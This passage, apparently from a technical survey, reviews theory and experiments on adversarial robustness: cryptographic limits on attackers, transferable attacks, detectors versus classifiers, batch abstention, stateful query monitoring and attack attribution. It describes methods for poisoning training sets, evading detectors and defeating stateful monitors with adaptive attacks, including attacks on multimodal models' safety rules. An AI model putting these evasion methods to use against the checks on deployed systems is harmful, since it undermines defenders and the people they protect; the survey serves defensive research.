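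Tavish McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied when extra computation helps models that accept both pictures and text. Stronger reminders of the model's safety rules helped against attacks that used its gradients to alter a picture, but only if the part that processes pictures had already had adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can apply its rules to an attacked picture only if its training lets it recognise what the picture shows. For attacks on images, computation at answer time seems to add to the benefit of adversarial training rather than replace it.

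## Does it help that attackers have limited computing power too?

Robust risk counts every harmful input within the budget, even one that no attacker could find in practice. Cryptographers use a less demanding standard. An attacker could read a message encrypted with a 128-bit key by trying every key, but at a billion billion keys per second this would take about ten trillion years, so people treat the message as safe. A classifier might be safe in the same way if its adversarial examples take far too long to find. The search would have to be hard for typical inputs, not only in the worst case.

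### Signing the inputs

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) presents the first tasks for which limits on the attacker's computing power provably help the defender. It protects the classifier with digital signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues used to build undetectable backdoors.

One of their constructions works as an addition to any task. Whoever produces an input x also creates a new pair of keys, signs x with the secret one, and attaches the signature and the public key needed to check it. The classifier checks the signature before it does anything else. If the signature is valid, an ordinary classifier labels x. If not, the input is rejected as tampered with. An attacker who wants to alter x has three options:

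- Keep the old signature. It doesn't fit the altered input, so the classifier rejects it.
- Forge a new signature. No efficient attacker can do this without the secret key.
- Attach a different public key and sign with the secret key that matches it. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the public key in an error-correcting code, so replacing it takes more bit flips than the budget allows.

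Suppose the ordinary classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, but flipping 20 bits is enough to fool it on 90%. Suppose a signature has 512 bits and the attacker may flip 1,000 bits, which the code can withstand. An efficient attacker then can't raise the error noticeably above 5%. An attacker with unlimited time can alter x and try every possible signature until one fits, which fools the classifier on 90% of inputs with at most 532 flips.

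Efficient attackers can still force a rejection by flipping a single bit. Garg and colleagues count that as a success for the defender, but some systems, such as a car reading a traffic sign, have to give an answer. The researchers therefore designed a separate task in which the classifier never rejects an input. Each input contains a string, a public key and many copies of one signature. The signature is valid in class 1 and is an invalid random string in class 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

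To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to damage every copy, which exceeds the budget. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs to replace only one copy, but has to forge the replacement. An efficient attacker therefore almost never succeeds, while an unbounded one succeeds on every input of class 0, which is half of all inputs.

Both constructions rely on a limited perturbation budget as well as on cryptography. The public key arrives with the input, so an attacker who could change the whole input could sign a new picture with a new key. Photographs don't normally come with signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of robustness. Marro and Lombardi's experiments on small image networks show little sign of it, since fast attacks came within about 5% of the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

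Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. When a task's examples are easy to generate, attackers' limited computing power can help a classifier only if some NP problems are hard on average. Suppose efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than unbounded ones on such a task. Anyone can then train a classifier, draw an example and write the question "does some permitted change fool the classifier?" as a logic formula. Some of these formulas have solutions that no efficient algorithm finds. Combining many of them gives puzzles that almost always have a solution, but that efficient algorithms almost never solve.

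### Where efficient attackers do just as well

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found conditions under which the attacker's limits don't help. They assumed that the n numbers in an input are independent of one another, and that the attacker may change a few of them by any amount. They used the error-region definition of a successful attack. If the classifier is wrong on a share μ of ordinary inputs, an efficient attacker can raise that share to ρ by changing, on average, at most

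(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

of the numbers. The attacker doesn't need to look inside the classifier, but has to be able to test inputs on it and find out their correct labels. The attack goes through the numbers in order:

1. The attacker fills in all the later numbers at random, many times over, and records how often the classifier gets the result wrong. This gives an estimate of the chance of an error.
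2. If some value for the next number would raise that chance by at least a small amount τ, the attacker uses it.
3. If the number's present value would lower the chance by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't.
4. Otherwise the attacker leaves the number alone.

Each change raises the chance of an error by at least about τ compared with doing nothing. A probability can't exceed 1, so the attacker makes at most about 1/τ changes on average. Each number left alone raises or lowers the chance by less than τ, and these effects mostly cancel, leaving a total of about τ√n. If τ is somewhat smaller than μ/√n, the chance almost never falls from μ to 0. Once every number is fixed, the classifier is either right or wrong, so the chance must be 0 or 1, and it is therefore almost always 1.

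For a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time on inputs of a million numbers, the formula gives a bound of about 46,000 changes to raise the error to 99%, which is less than 5% of the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, the bound is about 2,550, or most of the picture. If the classifier starts with an error of 1%, the bound is more than the number of values in the picture. Attackers with unlimited computing power can start from much smaller errors, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody leave open how far efficient attackers can match them.

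Photographs violate this theorem's assumption that the numbers in an input are independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Signed inputs also violate it, because the signature depends on the rest of the input, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the constructions of Garg and colleagues.

The independence assumption fits training data better, because training examples usually are drawn independently. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used the same algorithm to attack the training set. If a learner trained on a million examples would mislabel a particular input 10% of the time, replacing about 46,000 of those examples with other correctly labelled ones can raise the error rate on that input to 99%.

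### An attack, a defence or a watermark

In all these results, the attacker has to stay close to a given input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) removes that restriction. The attacker may send any input, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. The attacker wins only by sending inputs that the defender gets wrong and can't tell from ordinary ones.

This is a different problem from the one in the perturbation theorems. A photograph with every pixel shifted by up to 8/255 is a successful attack here only if the defender can't recognise that someone altered it. But the attacker may also send an entirely new photograph, which the perturbation theorems don't consider. We can therefore infer little about one setting from a proof about the other.

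Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

- **A defence.** The defender's classifier gets the attacker's inputs mostly right, or the defender notices the attack.
- **A transferable attack.** A single procedure, not aimed at any particular model, fools every defender within a stated resource limit.
- **A watermark.** The owner of a model has a set of ordinary-looking inputs that the model gets wrong, and a thief with limited resources can't correct these mistakes. An independently trained model would get them right, so the owner can use them to prove that someone copied the model.

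A thief who wants to remove a watermark faces the same problem as a defender under attack, because both must either recognise the special inputs or answer them correctly. If thieves can always do this, their method provides a defence. If they can't, the inputs are a watermark if someone with more resources could answer them correctly by training a new model, and a transferable attack if even that person would fail.

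The 2024 paper shows that transferable attacks exist using points on a circle, which a straight line through the centre divides into two classes. Half of the points arrive under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on data without decrypting it. The attacker learns roughly where the line is and sends an encrypted point close to it. The defender can compute an answer but can't see that the point is close to the line. In one setting, a defender who is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary points is wrong on about 5% of the attacker's inputs, despite having far more computing power than the attacker.

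### One attack for every defender

In October 2026, Gluch and colleagues proved that the watermark isn't needed if one side has enough of an advantage. They measure computing power by the size of a circuit, which is roughly the number of elementary operations. For any S, and any classification task that takes no more than about √S operations to learn, at least one of these exists:

- a transferable attack of size about S that works against every defender smaller than √S;
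- a defence of size about S that works against every attacker smaller than √S.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, if S = 10²⁴, one side can win with 10²⁴ operations, provided the other has fewer than 10¹². A modern graphics card carries out 10¹² operations in under a second. The task also has to be learnable with 10¹² operations. Training the best CIFAR-10 network took about 1.4 × 10²¹, and a task that needs that many would require an S of about 2 × 10⁴². The theorem therefore doesn't describe today's contests, in which neither side has such an advantage.

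It is still surprising that a single attack should work against everyone. Suppose there are three defenders and three attacks, and each attack fools a different defender. Every defender is vulnerable, but no attack works against all of them. The attacker can get around this by choosing an attack at random, which fools each defender a third of the time. The proof applies this idea to all possible circuits:

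1. Draw up a table with a row for every attacker and a column for every defender smaller than about √S. Each entry is a score that combines how often the defender labels the attacker's inputs correctly with how differently the defender flags them from ordinary inputs. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one.
2. Let both sides choose at random. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, this game has a value v. Some mix of attackers keeps every defender's average score at or below v, and some mix of defenders scores at least v against every attacker.
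3. These mixes could contain an astronomical number of circuits. However, by a result of Richard Lipton and Neal Young, a mix of about √S circuits is nearly as good. Together, √S circuits of size √S have size S, which is why the theorem needs a quadratic advantage.
4. If v is low, the mix of attackers is a transferable attack.
5. If v is high, the defender trains an ordinary classifier and uses the mix of defenders to check it. A secret coin toss decides what the defence flags: either the inputs that the checker finds suspicious, or those on which the checker and the classifier disagree. If the attacker's inputs often fool the classifier, the defence flags them at a different rate from ordinary inputs.

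The theorem counts even very weak protection as a defence. With the error parameter set to 1%, a transferable attack makes every small defender wrong at least 10% of the time, while the flag rates for attacks and ordinary inputs differ by less than one percentage point. A defence guarantees only that the classifier is wrong on less than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or that the flag rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. Detecting such a small difference could take hundreds of millions of inputs, and the defender still wouldn't know which of them were attacks.

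Gluch and colleagues point out that the watermark in the earlier theorem can serve as an attack, so that theorem also implies that either an attack or a defence must exist. But its guarantee is even weaker. For an attack with the same 10% error, it would allow the flag rates to differ by up to 80 percentage points.

Gluch and colleagues consider their result good news either way, because if no defence exists, defenders with those resources at least know that there is no point in trying harder. But the theorem doesn't show which alternative holds for a given task. It also gives no practical way to find the winning mix, because the table has exponentially many rows and columns.

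### Examples of both outcomes

Gluch and colleagues built a simpler task with a transferable attack, using only ordinary public-key encryption. Each input consists of a public key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of the bit. The label is the bit, so a learner can read it directly from the input. If the plain bit and the encrypted copy differ, the label is the bit that was encrypted.

The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another random bit next to it. A defender who can't break the encryption can't tell which label is correct and is wrong half the time. The defender can't flag the input either, because detecting a mismatch between the two bits requires the secret key. The attack needs very little computation and works against every efficient defender, no matter how much more computation it uses than the attacker.

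Any other task can acquire the same weakness. Suppose every picture in a cat-and-dog task comes with an encrypted 0, which leaves the label unchanged, while an encrypted 1 would reverse it. An attacker can attach an encrypted random bit instead, and no efficient defender can tell what the label should be. The difficulty comes entirely from the encrypted bit, so this isn't evidence that photographs on their own allow a transferable attack.

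Some defences work however much computing power the attacker has. For example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, and the label is 1 for every number at or above a secret threshold and 0 for the rest. If the largest training example labelled 0 is 412,000 and the smallest labelled 1 is 413,500, the defender can be wrong only about numbers between these two. The defender therefore flags all of them, which affects about 0.15% of ordinary inputs.

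### Tasks with many right answers

Step 5 of the proof works only if each input has a single correct label, so that if the checker and the classifier disagree, one of them is wrong. In a generative task such as translation, an input has many valid answers, so two correct translations may differ.

Gluch and colleagues designed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence with a fixed published model, if the stronger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic. The task is based on a long computation that nobody can shorten or speed up much by using more processors. An input at level ℓ contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps and a short proof that this state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. For an input at level 10,000, any state from level 10,100 onwards is far enough along. Ordinary inputs have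 low levels, and half of them arrive encrypted, which hides the level.

Suppose a defender uses about S operations to train a model and then publishes it. An attacker can find a weakness as follows:

1. The attacker gives the model an input at level 1 and then uses each answer as the next input.
2. Every correct answer raises the level, so about 2√S correct answers in a row would reach level S. With S = 10²⁴, that is 2 × 10¹² answers.
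3. The model can't go far beyond the steps that the defender computed during training, so sooner or later it fails.
4. The attacker encrypts the input on which it failed and sends it. To the defender, it looks like any other encrypted input.

A defender who computes after seeing the input can withstand this attack by continuing the computation from the state in the attacker's input, working on the encrypted data if necessary. An attacker with about S operations can't produce an input much above level S, so about √S further steps are always enough.

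This also rules out a transferable attack of size about S, since a defender of size about √S can answer whatever the attacker sends. The task therefore has neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence, although every published model that takes little enough computing power to run has its own weakness.

### What the extra computation proves

The theorem holds only if the published model uses far fewer than √S operations per answer, because a model that could use more could continue the computation itself. Spending more computation on each input therefore helps the defender, which fits the experiments in which reasoning models resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. But a reasoning model builds on what it learned in training, while the defence in the proof computes its answer without using the trained model. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether any task requires a robust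 defence to reuse the trained model.

They also proved a version that limits the attacker's data. The defender trains on K examples and collects about 4√K new ones after the input arrives. With K = 1,000,000, about 4,000 new examples are enough to withstand any efficient attacker who has seen at most 250,000. If the defender collects no new examples, an attacker can make any published model wrong at least about a quarter of the time, using inputs that the defender can't distinguish from ordinary ones.

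The result on the choice between attack and defence for classification tasks needs no cryptographic assumption, but the two generative results need several strong ones. Both rely on a form of fully homomorphic encryption in which each key belongs to a particular identity. The attacker receives some of these keys with the ordinary examples and uses them to check the model's answers to encrypted inputs. The version about computing time also assumes that some computations can't be sped up much by parallel processing, and that a short proof of a computation can be extended one step at a time. The version about data assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, and that someone can give a short proof that they have many signatures without revealing them.

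It is not known whether every learnable generative task has a transferable attack or a fixed defence once one side has a quadratic, or at least some polynomial, advantage. It is also not known whether some classification task has neither when the advantage is less than quadratic. The generative example can't settle the question about classification, because in a classification task, a defence that computes after seeing the input could be turned into a fixed one. The defender would publish an ordinary model and use that computation to flag the inputs that the model gets wrong.

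## Is detecting an attack easier than withstanding it?

A defender who can't label an altered picture correctly may still notice that something is wrong with it and refuse to answer. This looks easier, because the defender doesn't have to work out what the picture originally showed. A classifier that can also reject inputs as suspicious is called a detector.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the option to reject at most doubles the perturbation budget a defender can withstand, if computing time doesn't matter. He extended robust risk to cover detectors. Write f for the detector and c(x) for the true label of x. Then

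Risk with rejection(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ c(x), or there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε that f accepts and labels differently from c(x) ].

A detector can't score well by rejecting everything, because rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error. Rejecting an altered input always counts as a success, even if the change was harmless.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector is robust on a picture x at distance ε, and an attacker changes x into x̂ by moving it at most ε/2. Tramèr's classifier labels x̂ in two steps:

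1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search always finds something, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The detector never both accepts and mislabels an input that close to x, so the label is right.

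The classifier therefore withstands changes of ε/2 on every input where the detector withstands changes of ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs, because it copies every label the detector gives.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. The code that repeats each bit three times has only two valid strings, 000 and 111. One or two flips can't turn one into the other, so the receiver always notices them. To correct an error, the receiver picks the nearest valid string, which works for one flip but not for two. In the theorem, unaltered pictures correspond to the valid strings.

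Tramèr also proved a converse. Suppose a classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2. The defender can build a detector from it, as in Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack, by rejecting any incoming picture x̂ that is within ε/2 of a picture the classifier labels differently. Now suppose the attacker moves x by up to ε to get x̂, and the detector accepts x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this point correctly because it is robust on x, and gives it the same label as x̂ because otherwise the detector would have rejected x̂. The label of x̂ is therefore correct.

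Like Counter-Attack, this detector rejects ordinary pictures near a boundary. The converse would turn the best CIFAR-10 network of 2024 into a detector that withstands perturbations of 16/255 instead of 8/255, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall from about 94% to about 74%, the same as its accuracy on attacked ones.

### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. In 2022, researchers would have been suspicious of a claim that a new classifier had 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, because the best comparable network reached about 79%. A claim of 90% for a detector at 8/255 would have attracted less attention. But the theorem implies that such a detector could be turned into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, if computing time is ignored.

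He examined 14 published detectors and compared each with the best known classifier at half the detector's budget. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table gives some of his results.

| Dataset and distance | Detector's budget ε | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's claims | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ℓ2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
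| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

For example, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their detector reached 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. If so, searching around each rejected image would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45. The best classifier known reached 30% at that budget.

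Tramèr added up the error rates that some papers reported separately. Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their CIFAR-10 detector missed up to 19% of attacks at a budget of 4.0 and rejected up to 20% of ordinary pictures. The network also mislabelled 5% of ordinary pictures. Even if these errors never overlap, 56% of pictures remain safe. Their claim for handwritten digits is harder to believe. The budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of a different class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8.

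The audit doesn't prove that any of the claims are false, because a detector's inventors might have made a breakthrough in robust classification without realizing it. But most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and researchers later broke several of the 14 detectors. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already found ways around all ten proposed detectors they studied.

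The claims could also be true if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Later networks improved with more computation, but they also used far more training images, and they are still less robust than some of the old claims imply. The detector in the table with 81% at 20/255 implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255, while the best network of 2024 reaches only 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255.

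Results for certified defences closely match the theorem. One certified classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, so the theorem implies that a slow detector can reach 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a fast certified detector that reaches 37% at 8/255. For these defences, the option to reject inputs roughly doubles the budget they can withstand at similar accuracy.

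### Detectors that faced adaptive attacks

Recent detectors tested with adaptive attacks score much lower than the ones in the audit. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) describes a detector made of two networks. An ordinary classifier labels the picture, and a second network, the verifier, estimates how likely that label is. The detector rejects the picture if the estimate is too low. The verifier's training includes pictures altered to fool both networks.

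On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this detector caught about 39% of successful attacks when it rejected 5% of ordinary pictures, and 21.5% when it rejected 1%. The attacker had full knowledge of both networks. Attacks designed for four older kinds of detector got past them 97% to 100% of the time on all three datasets in the study. The new detector did better because it was trained on attacks. In one test, removing that training raised the share of attacks that got through from 54% to 99.8%.

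The improvement doesn't make detection better than robust classification. The attacks fooled the first network almost every time, so the pair protected only about 40% of pictures. Plain adversarial training protected 44% at the same budget in 2018, without rejecting any. The detector also gave little protection against a kind of change it hadn't seen in training. On CIFAR-10, about 96% of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 got through.

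*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, the detector alone kept a robust accuracy of 20.7% to 23.4% at a 5% false alarm rate.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

The classifier in Tramèr's proof is far too slow to use. If the detector is robust to changes of up to 8/255, the classifier has to search within 4/255 of a rejected picture. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine values in that range, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to check. A fast robust detector might therefore exist for a task where every robust classifier is slow.

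Results about data do carry over to detection, because they hold for slow classifiers too. If robust classification at budget ε needs a certain number of training examples, as in Schmidt and colleagues' task, then robust detection at 2ε needs at least as many. Tsipras and colleagues proved a conflict between accuracy and robustness, which carries over in the same way. (Tramèr gives the detector's budget for this result as ε/2, but his theorem yields 2ε.) In Tsipras and colleagues' example, rejection doesn't help even at the original budget, because the attacked inputs look exactly like ordinary inputs of the other class. A detector can't reject them without also rejecting the ordinary ones.

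Results about computing time don't extend to detection, because a fast detector would imply only that a slow classifier exists, which those results allow. Detection may still be hard for the same tasks, but showing this takes a separate argument. For example, in the task built from a pseudorandom generator, an attacker erases the first bit of a random string. No fast algorithm can tell the result from an ordinary input of the other class, so no fast detector can reject the altered string and accept the ordinary input.

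The theorem also counts attacks that are infeasible to find. Garg and colleagues' signed inputs are safe because efficient attackers can't forge a signature. But forged inputs do exist, so a classifier that searched everything near a rejected input could find one and accept it as genuine. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a robust classifier for that task, even though rejecting bad signatures works well in practice.

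Finally, the distance has to obey the triangle inequality, so two changes of size ε/2 can't add up to more than ε. This fails for stickers if we measure a change by the size of the smallest single patch that would cover it. One sticker in the top left corner and another in the bottom right are both small, but a patch that covered both would fill the whole picture.

### Detecting or correcting

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detection with what they call mitigation. A trainer publishes a model, and an attacker who has studied it sends a batch of inputs, with no limit on how far they differ from ordinary ones. In detection, the defender must flag the batch if the model gets too much of it wrong. In mitigation, the defender can either flag such a batch or replace the model's answers with better ones. In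 both cases, the defender may only rarely flag ordinary inputs.

For classification, they proved that one kind of defence exists exactly when the other does:

- A defender who can detect can also mitigate, by returning the model's own answers together with the flag. This is almost true by definition, because a mitigating defender is also allowed to flag.
- A defender who can mitigate can also detect, by comparing the better answers with the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the two sets of answers differ a lot, the model must be wrong or the batch must be suspicious.

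Unlike Tramèr's reduction, this one takes little extra computation and no extra data. It assumes an honest trainer, so it doesn't apply to models with undetectable backdoors.

The comparison fails for generation because correct answers can differ, so a defender who flagged every difference would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser proved, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that a defender can mitigate attacks but not detect them in a generative task with encrypted levels of difficulty, like the one described earlier. The defender can't tell whether an encrypted input is too hard for the published model, but can use fresh examples to answer it correctly.

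Gluch and Goldwasser released this version in April 2025. Their October 2026 paper with Struss, on attacks that work against every defender, is a new version that replaced it. The comparison of answers remains in the new version as a step in the proof about classification.

### Abstaining with the whole batch in view

A defender can do more by waiting for many inputs before answering any of them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for this setting that holds however much the attacker changes the inputs. The learner first trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker sees h and the training data, and can replace any of the n test inputs with anything. The learner then sees the whole test batch, without labels, and chooses which inputs to answer.

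The learner needs to see the whole batch. If it has to decide on each input separately, an attacker who finds one input that it accepts and misclassifies can send that input a million times. In a batch, a million copies of something that never appeared in training look suspicious.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, starts by accepting every input and then repeats the following steps:

1. Search the class of possible rules for one that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share η of the test batch, counting only inputs still accepted.
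2. If there is such a rule, reject every input on which it disagrees with h, and search again.
3. If there is none, stop and use h to label the remaining inputs.

The true rule is one of the candidates, because it agrees with h on the training examples. If the accepted inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a fraction η of the batch, the true rule would meet the condition in step 1 and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. So when it stops, these errors make up at most a fraction η of the batch. Each round rejects more than a fraction η of the batch, so there are at most 1/η rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same source.

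For a class with VC dimension v, the errors and the wrongly rejected unaltered inputs each make up at most about √(2v·log₂(2n)/n) of the batch. With v = 10 and a million examples of each kind, this is about 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can improve this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning needs far fewer examples to reach the same error, since its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

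This guarantee is useful against an attacker who wants the classifier to fail often, but not against one who needs only one mistake, because 2% of a million inputs is 20,000. It also doesn't limit how many altered inputs the learner rejects, which could be all of them. And it assumes that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, the best possible guarantee for errors and rejections together is of order √0.01, or 10%.

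The search for a disagreeing rule can also take too long. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) considers rules that output 1 exactly when all the bits in some set are 1. These rules are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but a fast way to learn them with this guarantee would also solve the long-standing open problem of quickly learning rules that combine several such conditions with "or". *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms that stay efficient in high dimensions for some basic classes, including linear boundaries. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), recent algorithms of this kind need assumptions about the training distribution but none about the test inputs.

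For neural networks, researchers have used statistical tests on batches of inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) compares a batch of pictures with a collection of clean ones, measuring how spread out the network's internal features are and how they respond to added noise. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test flagged 82% of batches of 10 attacked pictures and nearly all batches of 20 or more, under an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 at 4/255.

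An attacker can weaken this test by mixing in unaltered pictures. When 40 of the 50 pictures in a batch were unaltered, the test flagged only 35% of batches, even though the attack on the other ten wasn't adaptive. One of the test's two measurements, used alone, flagged 78%, but an adaptive attack reduced that measurement's detection rate to 61% on batches of 50 altered pictures. The test also doesn't identify which pictures were altered, and a harmless change in the kind of pictures people send can trigger it.

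### Watching sequences of queries

Attackers who can't see inside a network often have to submit many similar pictures before they find one that works. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed looking for this pattern. Their system stores each account's recent pictures in a compressed form that places similar pictures close together. For each new picture, it computes the average distance to the nearest ones in the account's history. If this distance is too small, the service cancels the account.

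The system can't detect an attacker who prepares the picture elsewhere, because the attacker sends no suspicious sequence of queries. Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, so the attacker can work on a substitute network and send only the finished picture. This attack doesn't always succeed.

Later systems compared queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts no longer helped attackers. These systems stopped standard attacks almost completely. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four systems with adaptive attacks, which adjusted to the systems' responses and raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

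A stricter similarity rule catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, such as someone whose security camera sends long runs of nearly identical frames. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved upper limits on the detection rate that describe this trade-off.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check to try to separate these cases. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the network's confidence scores follow a pattern over time that the researchers don't expect in ordinary video. In their tests, the system detected up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false alarms, and it withstood the 2023 attack. But that attack predates the second check, so an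 attack designed to defeat both checks might do better.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of its alarms are real.

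Chen and colleagues say some earlier research accepted a false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, 0.19% of alarms would be real. At the 0.1% rate Chen and colleagues chose for their own system, about 9% would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.01%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector catches only 21.5% of adaptive attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, so about one in 470 of its alarms would be real.

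The defender can accept this if an alarm has a minor consequence, such as asking the user for another photograph, but not if it means closing an account. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a tenth of all inputs were attacks, as might happen with a spam filter, 91% of the alarms from the 95% detector would be real.

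## Can an attack be traced to its method or its author?

A defender who has noticed an attack may want to know where it came from. Attribution can mean identifying any of four things:

- the algorithm that computed the change to the picture;
- the algorithm's settings, such as the perturbation budget or the number of steps;
- the model that the attacker used to compute the change, which may be the defender's own network or a substitute;
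- the person or group responsible.

Courts and governments can punish only people and groups, but nearly all the experiments are about algorithms, settings and models.

### The deterrence argument

Nicholson and Emanuele studied attribution because they thought the threat of being identified might deter attackers. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) made the same argument by analogy with cyberattacks, where attribution can lead to sanctions or prosecution. Security analysts identify hacking groups partly by their malware and habits, and Dotter and colleagues hoped adversarial examples would contain similar clues.

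For a calculating attacker, deterrence depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an attack is worth $10,000 and the penalty is $100,000. The attacker should hold back only if the chance of punishment is above 10%. Now suppose the defender notices 39% of attacks, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector did on CIFAR-10, and identifies the method in 85% of those. If the method leads to a person one time in 20, the chance of punishment is about 1.7%. The one in 20 is invented, since none of the experiments measured it, but the example shows that naming the method accurately isn't enough. (An attacker who overestimates the risk may still hold back.)

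Attribution may also be useful even if it doesn't identify the attacker. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) points out that a defender who knows which attack is in use can train against it.

### The DARPA programme

In July 2020 the US military research agency DARPA invited proposals for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), a programme covering adversarial examples and faked images, video, audio and text. DARPA's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020) explains that the tools behind such attacks and the people using them are often unknown, and that recovering the tools "may aid in identifying an adversary".

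The first phase was to produce algorithms that identify an attack's toolchain, the tools and steps used to create the attack. The second was to build large databases of toolchains. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA eventually wanted methods that could learn a new signature from a few attacks, group related attacks automatically and handle internet-scale data.

DARPA also expected the tools to reveal something about the attacker's skill. In two examples from Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020), a slightly modified public tool would suggest someone able to adapt existing software, while an attack unlike any known one might come from a highly skilled group with significant resources.

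The programme was still on a Pentagon list in May 2022, under a new leader, according to DOT&E's *RED* (2022). It funded the two studies below on recovering perturbations and identifying the attacker's model, and DARPA also funded Nicholson and Emanuele. Members of the group behind those two studies published a 100-page survey in March 2024, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks*. The programme's public output seems to consist mainly of such papers. DARPA's *RED* page describes the aims but lists no results, end date or finished database. By contrast, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD, a DARPA programme on defending AI systems against deception, was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and pass its tools to other parts of the Defense Department.

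### Telling 17 attacks apart

Nicholson and Emanuele treated attribution as an ordinary classification task. They attacked pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and trained a second network to name the attack. I will call such a network an attributor. Both the attacked network and the attributor were ResNet50s, a standard 50-layer design, and the attacked one had no defences. There were five attacks:

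- FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves every pixel by the full budget;
- PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, which takes many small steps along the gradient (250 here);
- PGD with an ℓ2 budget;
- Square, the random patch attack that is part of AutoAttack;
- a universal patch, which covers part of the picture with a visible pattern.

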